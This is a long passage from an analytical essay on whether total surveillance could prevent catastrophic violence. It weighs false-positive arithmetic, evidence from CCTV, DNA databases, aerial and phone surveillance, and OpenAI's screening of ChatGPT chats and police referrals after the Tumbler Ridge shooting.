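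These figures are for one check per person, whereas the High-tech Panopticon interprets a live feed. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per person per day, the system would raise 8 million false alarms a day and flag the average person about once every three years. To flag no more than a hundred innocent people per plotter a year, it could wrongly flag the average person only once every 10,000 years. The security specialist Bruce Schneier made a similar calculation about data searches for terrorists, quoted in the blog post *Bruce Schneier again* (2006). He found that even 99.9999 percent accuracy, which he called absurd, would leave 2,750 false alarms a day.

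A system that detects 99 percent of 8,000 attackers misses 80 of them, which is far too many if one successful attack would be fatal. Its designers could make it more sensitive, but it would then flag more harmless people. According to *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025), an article about data mining, programs that look for extremely rare and dangerous acts have to put avoiding misses first, so they must accept many false positives and narrow them down afterwards.

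### The search for terrorists

After September 11, 2001, US agencies considered mining databases for signs of terrorist planning. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that this could not work. They wrote that a test with 99 percent accuracy would identify about 3 million of 300 million Americans as potential terrorists. Investigating them would cost a great deal and take people away from genuine leads.

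They also doubted that software could learn what to look for. Companies build models of credit card fraud from many thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, and each was different. Looking for anything unusual instead might be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could take care to act normally.

Their main example is Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. After the September 11 attacks, he searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers, so there were about 240 other people on it for each hijacker. It missed the other 14, although Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

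The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar conclusion. It judged the automated identification of terrorists neither feasible nor desirable, because false leads would exhaust investigators. It contrasted this with baggage screening, where software gets plenty of examples to learn from because travelers often pack forbidden items by mistake and an inspector can open a bag to see whether the machine was right. The report's committee knew of no data set that correctly labeled a varied group of terrorists and other people.

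More data doesn't automatically solve this problem. The National Research Council committee pointed out that the more aspects of a person's behavior analysts combine, such as travel, purchases and phone calls, the more likely the result is to look unusual. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the same point about watchlists and profiles. In a population of millions or billions, even extremely rare coincidences are certain to happen to somebody.

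The committee did see a use for searching data about known suspects and their contacts. It also agreed that software could help analysts decide where to look first, as long as nobody was arrested or searched based on the software's output alone.

### A second look

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to a US Senate committee. He accepted that with 99.9 percent accuracy and 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a single search would flag 2,997 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. But he said real systems screen in stages, so only people flagged at one stage go on to the next, and they don't punish everyone a single search flags. He also thought software could learn from more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons.

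Screening in stages greatly reduces false alarms in the worldwide example. Suppose the guardian looks more closely at the 8 million harmless people and 7,920 attackers it has flagged, clearing 99 percent of the harmless people and recognizing 99 percent of the attackers. About 80,000 harmless people and 7,841 attackers would remain flagged, or about ten harmless people per attacker, which is well within Bostrom's standard. But the number of missed attackers would rise from 80 to 159. Taipale answers that investigators can recover some of the missed attackers by tracing the contacts of those they have identified.

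The closer look has to use new information, because the same software examining the same footage again would probably make the same mistakes. Investigators would have to read the person's messages, check their purchases and bank records, or ask questions. The National Research Council committee thought this intrusion was unavoidable. Without a near-perfect profile of a terrorist, no system can open only terrorists' records. In the example, investigators would examine the private lives of about a thousand harmless people for every attacker.

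Taipale suggested removing names from the data during the early stages and requiring legal approval before investigators learned more about anyone. He conceded that each stage further reduces privacy, and that researchers still had to find out whether real systems could limit that loss to an acceptable level. A second stage also adds less under total observation, because the guardian has already collected most of the information it could ask for.

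Spending ten minutes on each of 8 million alarms a day would take about 167,000 human officers working eight-hour shifts without a break. Bostrom's idea of showing each suspicious feed to 100 random citizens would require 800 million viewings a day, or one for every ten people on Earth.

### Does better AI change the sums?

Jonas, Harper and the committee were writing about the statistical software of the 2000s. Progress was slow for some time afterwards, at least in one field with the same problem, detecting intrusions into computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning systems for this task still had false-positive rates of around 1 percent, and only rare exceptions reached 0.1 percent.

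Current AI can follow a conversation or interpret a video far better than those systems could. It could take over much of the work of the 167,000 officers and use context to dismiss many false alarms, for instance by recognizing that the person mixing chemicals is a chemistry teacher preparing a class. The number of false alarms would fall in proportion to the false-positive rate. A rate of one in a million would mean 8,000 false alarms per round of checks, about one for each attacker.

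AI can identify attackers in advance only if something observable distinguishes them from harmless people. To raise the probability that someone is dangerous from one in a million to 1 percent, the guardian needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as common among attackers as among harmless people. Growing a dangerous pathogen in a garage might meet that standard. Taking a knife from a kitchen drawer doesn't come close, however well the software interprets the scene. Better AI therefore helps most with harms that require distinctive preparation, and least with sudden violence in which every step but the last is ordinary.

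### Attackers who hide, retry, cooperate or hurry

The model treats m as fixed, but attackers would look for gaps in coverage. If 1 percent of places had no sensors, an attacker who chose a place at random would go unseen 1 percent of the time, and one who knew where the gaps were could go unseen every time. Taipale replies that avoiding detection can itself be a clue. When British forces set up roadblocks against the Irish Republican Army, they often watched the side roads to see who turned off. That works if few innocent people behave the same way. But if one in a thousand of the tags in Bostrom's scheme broke down on a given day, 8 million people would go unmonitored, and a few saboteurs would be hard to find among them.

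Repeated attempts raise the risk if the guardian stops an attack without stopping the attacker. At a miss rate of 1 percent, someone who tries ten times has almost a 10 percent chance of success, and 8,000 such people would succeed about 765 times, even if each stopped after one success. The guardian could prevent this by detaining people after their first attempt, but then false alarms would also lead to detention. New attackers would also appear over time. If the residual replaced 1 percent of its members each year, another 8,000 people would make attempts over a century, and the guardian would have to halve its miss rate to keep the same chance of avoiding disaster.

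Plots by groups are easier to stop. Suppose an attack takes five people, as in Bostrom's example of a germ that a small team could make in a year. If the guardian has a 10 percent chance of missing each member, independently of the others, it misses all five once in 100,000 plots. That miss rate is low enough even if one success would be fatal. Long preparation helps in the same way. A guardian with only a one in five chance of noticing a plot in any given week would miss it for a year about nine times in a million.

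Both results depend on the chances of detection being independent, but a team that works in one well-hidden basement may escape notice every week for the same reason. Still, conspirators have to deal with one another. Jonas and Harper describe how the September 11 hijackers shared apartments, phone numbers and credit cards. The authorities already suspected two of them and knew they were in the country. Following those two might have exposed enough of the others to disrupt the plot, without any surveillance of the wider population. The National Research Council committee mentions a harder case, in which each member buys a harmless amount of a chemical and only the group's total is dangerous. To spot that, investigators would need to know who is in touch with whom and what they buy, but they wouldn't need cameras in anyone's home.

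Very short preparation, by contrast, would require a guardian to watch almost continuously and still arrive in time to prevent the violence. If it checked each home for a moment once an hour, it would catch a five-minute preparation about one time in twelve.

The guardian could gain time only by acting on a person's intentions before they took any visible step. In 2008 the National Research Council committee found that scientific support for reading mental states from behavior and physiology was strongest for simple emotions and weak for deception. It found no support for reading terrorist intent this way.

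## Does closer surveillance reduce violence?

No government has watched everyone, so nobody can directly test the argument for total observation. But police and intelligence agencies have used public cameras, surveillance aircraft, DNA records and bulk phone data for years, and researchers have measured how some of these affected crime.

### Where violence happens

Much of the worst violence happens where public cameras can't reach. Partners or relatives killed about 47,000 women and girls in 2025, or 60 percent of all women and girls killed intentionally that year, according to Global Issues' *Five women killed every hour by partners or family members* (2026), a reprint of a United Nations news report. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* (2026) reports an annual toll of 45,000 to 51,000 over the past several years.

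The pattern for men is different. *137 women and girls killed every day by intimate partners* (2025), a release from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, attributes only 11 percent of killings of men in 2024 to partners or relatives. About four in five homicide victims worldwide are men, so partners and relatives commit roughly a fifth of all killings. Watching only public places could therefore prevent many killings, although acquaintances and strangers also kill people indoors.

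Police never learn of most assaults. Global Issues reports that 840 million women and girls have experienced physical or sexual violence in their lifetimes, and only 7 percent of women who experience it go to the police. In the European Union, 64 percent of survivors confide in someone close to them, but only 14 percent tell the police.

This complicates the premise that preparation is visible only to someone who is watching. That may be true of a first attack, such as the one in the kitchen. But when abuse has gone on for months, a sister or friend often knows, and the police don't because the victim thinks reporting it would be dangerous or useless. She may be right. In data UN Women collected from 54 countries, between 63 and 97 percent of reported cases ended without a conviction. A camera in the home would reveal the abuse to the authorities, but it wouldn't make them act on it.

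Between 2010 and 2025, homicide rates fell nearly twice as fast as rates of femicide (the killing of women because they are women) in the Americas, and about 1.5 times as fast in Europe. Crime prevention that worked mainly in public places would produce this pattern, but the figures don't show why the rates diverged.

### Cameras in public places

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television (CCTV) from 40 years of research. Each compared crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a similar area that didn't. The figures below come from the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police.

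| Type of crime, place or scheme | Evaluations | Crime with cameras, compared with areas without |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 13% lower |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | no significant difference |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| City and town centers | 33 | no significant difference |
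| Cameras plus several other measures | 14 | 34% lower |

Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, converted the violent crime result into a reduction of about 4 percent, with a margin of error that runs from a slight increase in violence to a fall of a tenth or more. The evaluations therefore make a large average effect on violence unlikely, though they don't prove that cameras have no effect. Security World Market quotes Piza as advising cities with a violence problem to consider whether another strategy would be a better use of the money.

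The College of Policing rates the review's evidence on impact as very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues gave the review a low score on a standard checklist, partly because it lacked an assessment of each study's risk of bias. The results also varied widely between evaluations. Alexandrie's stricter review, *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017), covered only seven randomized and natural experiments. According to Security World Market, these showed that cameras cut crime by 24 to 28 percent on public streets and in urban subway stations. That figure covers crime in general, so it doesn't contradict the weak result for violence.

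*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, by Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, examines a large camera program in Medellín, Colombia, where chance largely determined which places got cameras. Crimes and arrests both fell. The city had not hired more people to watch the screens, and prosecutors couldn't use the footage. If the cameras had worked by helping police catch people, arrests should have risen, at least at first. The researchers concluded that the cameras had scared offenders off.

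China has come closest to watching all public space, with about 200 million public cameras by 2018, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, compared Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with rising crime may buy more cameras, which could make it look as if cameras fail to reduce crime or even increase it. To correct for this, they used the fact that cities where camera manufacturers already operated tended to install more cameras. Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime that is visible in public. They estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373.

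The Chinese result depends on the assumption that a nearby camera factory affects crime only through the number of cameras. But a factory town might also be richer or grow faster, which could affect crime too. Still, publicly visible crime fell most, which is a good sign that the cameras had an effect and suggests that they had less effect on violence in private.

### Baltimore from the air

In 2016, Baltimore police tried to watch most of the city at once from a small plane. It made 64 flights and took more than 758,000 images, and police used the results in briefings on 105 cases, including 15 shootings and five homicides, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. The police had not told the public about the flights, and they stopped them after the press found out.

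The police department tried again openly from May to October 2020. The planes recorded outdoor movement every second during daylight. The images were too coarse to show a face, but analysts could follow a dot away from a shooting until it passed a street camera or license plate reader that might identify the person or car. The department wanted help with murders, nonfatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings.

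RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) reports that the planes provided evidence in only 10 percent of the crimes they were meant to help solve, partly because they flew only by day and the pilot began with one aircraft instead of three. Among cases still unsolved after a day, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for those with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, or perhaps 11 additional serious crimes solved in six months. RAND had not yet measured whether the flights reduced crime. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for both the flights and the research.

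Only 17 of the 121 homicides in Baltimore between May 1 and August 20 happened while the planes were flying and within their range, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*. More aircraft and night cameras would have raised that number, but planes can't see inside houses.

The police had promised that the program would track people to and from crime scenes, but the *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR)*, by the Policing Project at New York University, found that some tracking requests had no link to a crime scene. It also found that the program stored far more data, for far longer, than public statements suggested. A federal appeals court later held that the program violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

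### DNA databases

A DNA database helps police identify people after a crime, but it doesn't record where they go or what they do. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, uses a large expansion of Denmark's database to compare similar offenders with and without a DNA record. Registration reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42 percent. Registered offenders were also more likely to find work, enroll in education and live in a more stable family.

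The effect lasted at least three years, according to the Manhattan Institute (2020), a conservative research organization. Popular Science's *DNA databases may deter criminals, but at what cost?* reports smaller effects from Doleac's earlier study of seven US states. Violent offenders who had given a DNA sample were 17 percent less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders were 6 percent less likely.

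These are some of the strongest results in the field, and they come from a measure that leaves most people alone. They apply to people whom a court or the police have already dealt with and who know that the state has their DNA. A man with no criminal record, like the one in the kitchen, would not be in the database. His victim would also usually know who he was, so DNA would add little to his risk of being caught.

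### Predicting where and when

Accurate forecasts of where crime will happen would let police watch those places and ignore the rest. In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested software that forecast property crime in small squares of the city. In an evaluation published in 2014, the RAND researchers Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood compared districts that used the forecasts with districts that used ordinary crime maps over seven months, and found no statistically significant difference in property crime. The trial was small, and commanders didn't all follow the plan, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

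In 2023 the news organization The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported, a success rate below half a percent. The rate for robberies and aggravated assaults was 0.6 percent. A Plainfield police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the forecasts, which weakens the possible objection that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes.

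Police have done better by concentrating on places and people with a known history of violence. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) examines brief, intermittent police crackdowns on small areas of Fortaleza, Brazil. The average crackdown reduced violent crime there by 35 percent, and the researchers found no sign that it moved to nearby areas or later hours. They suggest that offenders' uncertainty about when police would appear may have helped.

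Baltimore changed its approach with its Group Violence Reduction Strategy, which focuses on the groups and individuals most involved in violence and combines targeted policing with outreach and services. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and the National Bureau of Economic Research found homicides about 25 percent below what they would have expected from national trends and the city's own past, according to Conduit Street's *New Research Links Baltimore City's Violence Reduction Strategy To Declining Crime* (2026). The comparison covers 2022 to 2025, when Baltimore changed in other ways too, and it can't separate the effect of the policing from that of the social services. But the estimated effect is much larger than any researchers have shown for the planes, and the strategy required the police to know a great deal about a few people.

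### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passersby with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police usually run it from a van on a busy street. According to the force's annual report, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. Officers made 962 arrests.

That is roughly one false alert per 300,000 faces, far below the 0.1 percent rate assumed earlier for a search for attackers. More than 99 percent of the alerts were correct. But matching a face to a photograph of someone the police already want is much easier than judging whether a stranger is about to hurt someone, and the officer who stops the person can check the match. Eight of the 10 false alerts concerned Black people, which critics cited as evidence of bias, while the force said the number was too small to show it.

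Arresting a wanted person also doesn't necessarily prevent an assault. Some of those arrested had missed a court date or were wanted for theft, and even a wanted violent offender might not have attacked anyone that week. Sometimes the link to prevention is more direct, as in January 2025, when an alert in south London led officers to a registered sex offender who was out with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. Researchers can't use the number of arrests to estimate how many assaults the cameras prevent. They would have to compare violence in similar areas with and without cameras, or follow what happens when wanted people stay at large longer.

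### Phone records

After September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom and when but not what they said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found no case in which the program directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

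The government replied that this measure of value was too narrow, because the records also let officials quickly rule out a domestic link to a foreign threat. President Obama pointed to one of the September 11 hijackers, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and said the program was designed to catch such calls. The board answered that agencies had failed to share what they already knew about the man and could have obtained his records by other means. Two of the board's five members dissented from parts of its report.

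In July 2014, by contrast, the same board found that another program, which collects the communications of particular foreigners abroad, had helped to discover and disrupt specific plots. Both programs were secret and large, but this one started from named targets rather than from everyone. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since only the targeted program collected the content of messages. It does suggest that collecting records on everyone added little to what investigators could learn by starting from suspects.

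### Deterrence, arrest and interruption

Surveillance can reduce violence by deterring attackers, helping police arrest offenders before they can attack again, or letting someone interrupt an attack in progress.

The evidence is strongest for deterrence. Crimes and arrests both fell in Medellín, which is hard to explain in any other way, and the Danish offenders reoffended less once police were more likely to identify them. An op-ed in the newsletter Probable Causation argues from such studies that certainty of punishment deters crime far more effectively than severity, and that cameras increase certainty. Much as in Bentham's tower, the Medellín cameras worked although nobody was watching more closely.

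But deterrence depends on what people expect to happen when they're seen. Across the 76 evaluations, schemes in which operators watched the live footage reduced crime by 15 percent, while those without active monitoring had no significant effect. Perhaps offenders eventually learn that nothing happens when a camera records them. In Washington, DC, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly gave body cameras to about half of 2,224 police officers and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on civilian complaints, which also suggests that recording people isn't enough to change how they behave. But the officers may already have been used to scrutiny, or the cameras may have influenced colleagues who weren't wearing them.

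Evidence that faster arrests reduce violence is weaker. The Baltimore planes helped solve a few more crimes, and London's vans find wanted people, but neither result shows how much violence the people caught would otherwise have committed. DNA registration makes people who reoffend easier to identify, so some of its benefit could come from arrests. Anker and colleagues nonetheless interpret the fall in reoffending mainly as deterrence.

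Total observation depends most on interrupting violence, because no other mechanism works on someone who doesn't care about being caught. Ordinary camera schemes fall far short of this. Gaffney and colleagues describe British control room operators who watched crimes happen and could only call the emergency number, where their calls got no priority. A randomized trial in Newark, New Jersey, which Piza and three other researchers published in 2015, addressed this weakness by adding a camera operator and two patrol cars that responded only to what the operators saw. Violent crime and disorder fell significantly compared with similar areas. The trial doesn't show whether the police were stopping fights or whether people behaved better because patrol cars kept turning up.

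The College of Policing notes that none of the possible mechanisms in its reviews had been tested empirically. Researchers usually count crimes, so a crime that someone interrupts in its first seconds may go uncounted or be counted as an attempted assault. Studies of response times and injuries would be more useful here than further studies of recorded crime.

### From partial to total observation

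The average camera scheme has done little to reduce violence, but that doesn't settle what watching everyone would do. The schemes covered only some streets for some hours, with few people watching and slow responses. Offenders could also move out of view, though they seem to do so less than people assume, since only six of 50 evaluations that looked for displacement reported any. Better coverage probably helps, but adding cameras doesn't always improve coverage, because extra cameras in one square don't film the next street. The College of Policing reports a significant correlation between coverage and reductions in crime, while Gaffney and colleagues found that installing cameras more densely didn't necessarily produce larger effects.

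In the Danish study, Anker and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent increase in the probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2 percent. Probable Causation reports that police make an arrest in about half of reported violent crimes across the United States, and in only 28 percent in Houston. As a rough extrapolation, if the Danish relationship held all the way up to certain detection, the share of crime remaining would be the square of the starting probability. Violence would fall by 75 percent starting from 50 percent, and by about 92 percent starting from Houston's 28 percent.

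The calculation shows how a modest effect at today's detection rates could be consistent with a large effect at much higher ones, but its numbers are not forecasts. Anker and colleagues measured much smaller changes, among Danish offenders who already had a record, and the people who are easiest to deter would stop first. Those who remained would include people who are drunk, enraged or suicidal, who may not be deterred by another increase in the risk of arrest. Armstrong's "near-perfect deterrence" is an optimistic version of the same extrapolation.

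Even a 92 percent reduction would fall far short of the reliability Bostrom wants, and it wouldn't extend to the "apocalyptic residual," his term for people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. For this group, the relevant evidence is on whether surveillance helps interrupt attacks. The Newark trial is encouraging, but it involved street violence and patrol cars a few minutes away.

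Extrapolating to homes is even less reliable. None of the evaluations put cameras in private rooms, and the crimes that cameras reduced most, such as car theft, are ones where a stranger picks a target and can pick another. A man who attacks his partner usually has only one target. He may also rely on her silence, which would protect him less if a camera recorded the attack, so surveillance could be more effective at home than on the street. But a camera would protect her only if someone acted on the footage, and most of the cases that women already report don't end in a conviction.

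## What happens when an AI company watches its users for signs of violence?

Cameras and aircraft record what people do in public, while chatbot companies can see what people type when they are alone, which sometimes includes what they intend to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, searches its users' conversations for signs of planned violence. In one case it flagged a user more than seven months before she carried out a deadly attack.

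### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

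Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

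O'Leary's letter is dated February 26, two days after Solomon and other ministers met the company. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. She also wrote that under its current rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, followed in September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the chats. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

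OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them, partly because the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later the province announced its own suit in California (Mall 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

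Nobody has shown that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. The police would have needed legal grounds to act, and the effect of their action would have had to last until February. OpenAI's monitoring worked, at least at first. A guardian that watched everyone would still have had to decide, as OpenAI's reviewers did, what to do about someone who had typed alarming things but not yet hurt anybody.

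Total observation would still have covered the second account and any preparations at home. A sensor in the house might also have raised the alarm after the first two killings, giving the police and the school some time to protect the other six victims.

### How the monitoring works

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company looks for signs of violence. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave, using blocklists, AI models that reason about a conversation, and classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. When a tool flags an account or conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the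 company notifies law enforcement. OpenAI does not share most bans for violence with anyone besides the user.

This is the kind of staged screening that Taipale described, but the later stages add little new information. OpenAI's reviewers can see more of the conversation than the part that triggered the flag, but they are still reading what one person typed. They can't visit the house, ask a relative or check whether the person owns a gun. The police can do those things, which is a reason to involve them early, but doing so also exposes the person to a police inquiry based on a chat.

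OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes its reviewers as a "small team", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group responsible for millions of messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One woman in the article, Sarah, used to feel she read people's diaries for a living.

Suppose 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the automated tools flagged one user in 100,000, reviewers would have 12,000 accounts to read each week. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 people working full time. OpenAI doesn't publish the real number of flags.

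OpenAI noted in its April post that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. The company has since given ChatGPT "safety summaries", which supply context about possible danger. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in harm-to-others cases improved by 52 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, and the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Those tests measured how ChatGPT replies, so they don't show how often the company recognizes a dangerous person.

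### From planning to risk

According to O'Leary's letter, reviewers in June 2025 looked for "planning" that was credible and imminent, but by February 2026 the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user could pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. The April post repeats this wording. Reviewers can therefore refer someone without knowing whom the person might attack, how or when.

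The company began this change before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria. But looser criteria catch only the cases that someone checks against them. Reviewers might have reconsidered Van Rootselaar's account if they had gone back over the accounts they had already banned, but O'Leary did not mention such a review in the letter.

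There is a good case for loosening the test, because people who are about to commit violence don't usually write out a complete plan, and a rule that requires one will miss most of them. But the target, weapon and date best distinguish a plan from other talk about violence, which OpenAI acknowledges can be fictional, historical, political or personal. Suppose a user writes for weeks about hating his former classmates and asks how earlier school attacks unfolded. He might be a novelist, a lonely student who would never hurt anyone, or a future attacker. Without a target or a date, the reviewer has to rely on tone, repetition and judgment.

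If OpenAI would now refer an account more than seven months before an attack, it must also be using "imminent" to mean something closer to "possible at any time" than "about to happen". Many more people meet that standard.

O'Leary's assurance is also hard to evaluate because she already knew what the user had done. OpenAI could test it by mixing the June 2025 file with several hundred others from banned accounts, giving them to reviewers who don't recognize the case, and counting how many they would refer under the new criteria. The criteria would look very good if the reviewers referred Van Rootselaar's file and five others. But if they referred half the files, the company would be promising to report a great many people to the police who will never attack anyone.

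### Two hundred referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

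If ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every six million users. UN figures on the killing of women imply nearly 400,000 homicides a year worldwide. If ChatGPT's users killed at the average rate, they would commit about 15,000 homicides in three months, or roughly 70 for each referral. Users may well be less violent than average, and the referrals also cover threats that would never have led to a death. Even so, the monitoring must be reaching only a small part of serious violence.

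The number doesn't measure accuracy. Anywhere from almost none to all of the 200 people might have been about to attack someone. A low total could mean that OpenAI refers only the clearest cases, that few violent people confide in a chatbot, or that reviewers don't get to most flags in time.

OpenAI already publishes more detail about government requests for its users' data. Its *Trust & transparency* page has the latest figures, and it reported the earlier ones separately.

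| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content (legal demands such as subpoenas) | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI also reported that, for the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. A similar table for police referrals would show how many flags led to a review, how many reviews led to a referral, and what the police found. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but as Rijo notes, OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will include.

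### The farmer in Brazil

To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, which Rijo summarizes, was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and left on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

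His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show that the conversation began as a story, that the chatbot steered it toward violence, or that the man kept returning to a plan while it urged him to get help. OpenAI's policy has its own reviewers read flagged messages in context, so if the lawyer is right, the investigators who had him locked up saw less of the conversation than the company could.

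The dates also show how little readers can learn from the quarterly figure. If the man spent 54 days in custody before August 13, the police arrested him around June 20. OpenAI's referral must have come before that, so the company's main example of a successful referral isn't one of the 200 it reported for July to September.

If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. Street cameras would have missed the threat because it was to a member of the man's family. But he had written about it for two months, so nobody needed a camera in his house to learn of it. Chat records weaken the premise that only someone watching a person directly can see preparations for violence. Some people reveal their intentions to a machine long before they act, though others, like the man in the kitchen who tells nobody, leave no such record.

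### Evasion

Banning Van Rootselaar didn't keep her off ChatGPT, and it may have made her harder to track. OpenAI's reviewers knew about her first account and could have monitored it. Once they closed it, they depended on software to link her to her next one. A banned user can also switch to another company's chatbot, or run a model on a home computer, where no company sees the conversation.

The company could make evasion harder by checking every user's identity, and rival companies could share lists of people they had banned. Both measures would collect more information about everyone to find a few people. OpenAI already has a limited form of identity checking. It estimates from users' behavior whether they are under 18, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can confirm their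 age through an outside verification company.

People can evade the monitoring most easily by not typing anything incriminating. They learn this from publicity about referrals, though someone in distress may keep confiding in a chatbot anyway. The monitoring is therefore most likely to catch people who are impulsive, lonely or careless, and least likely to catch patient attackers who know about it. Bostrom's argument is about a few patient attackers, so partial monitoring could prevent some murders without giving much protection against a catastrophe.

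### Pressure to report more

An AI company that watches its users for signs of violence has a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases and let the police sort them out. A missed warning can lead to victims, lawsuits and angry politicians, while a mistaken referral usually frightens one person, who may never learn why the police came. OpenAI now faces 37 claims and a provincial government in court over a single decision not to report. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* also reports an investigation by several US states and a suit by Florida.

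OpenAI has widened its response. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The October post added that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company is also working to apply its stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent.

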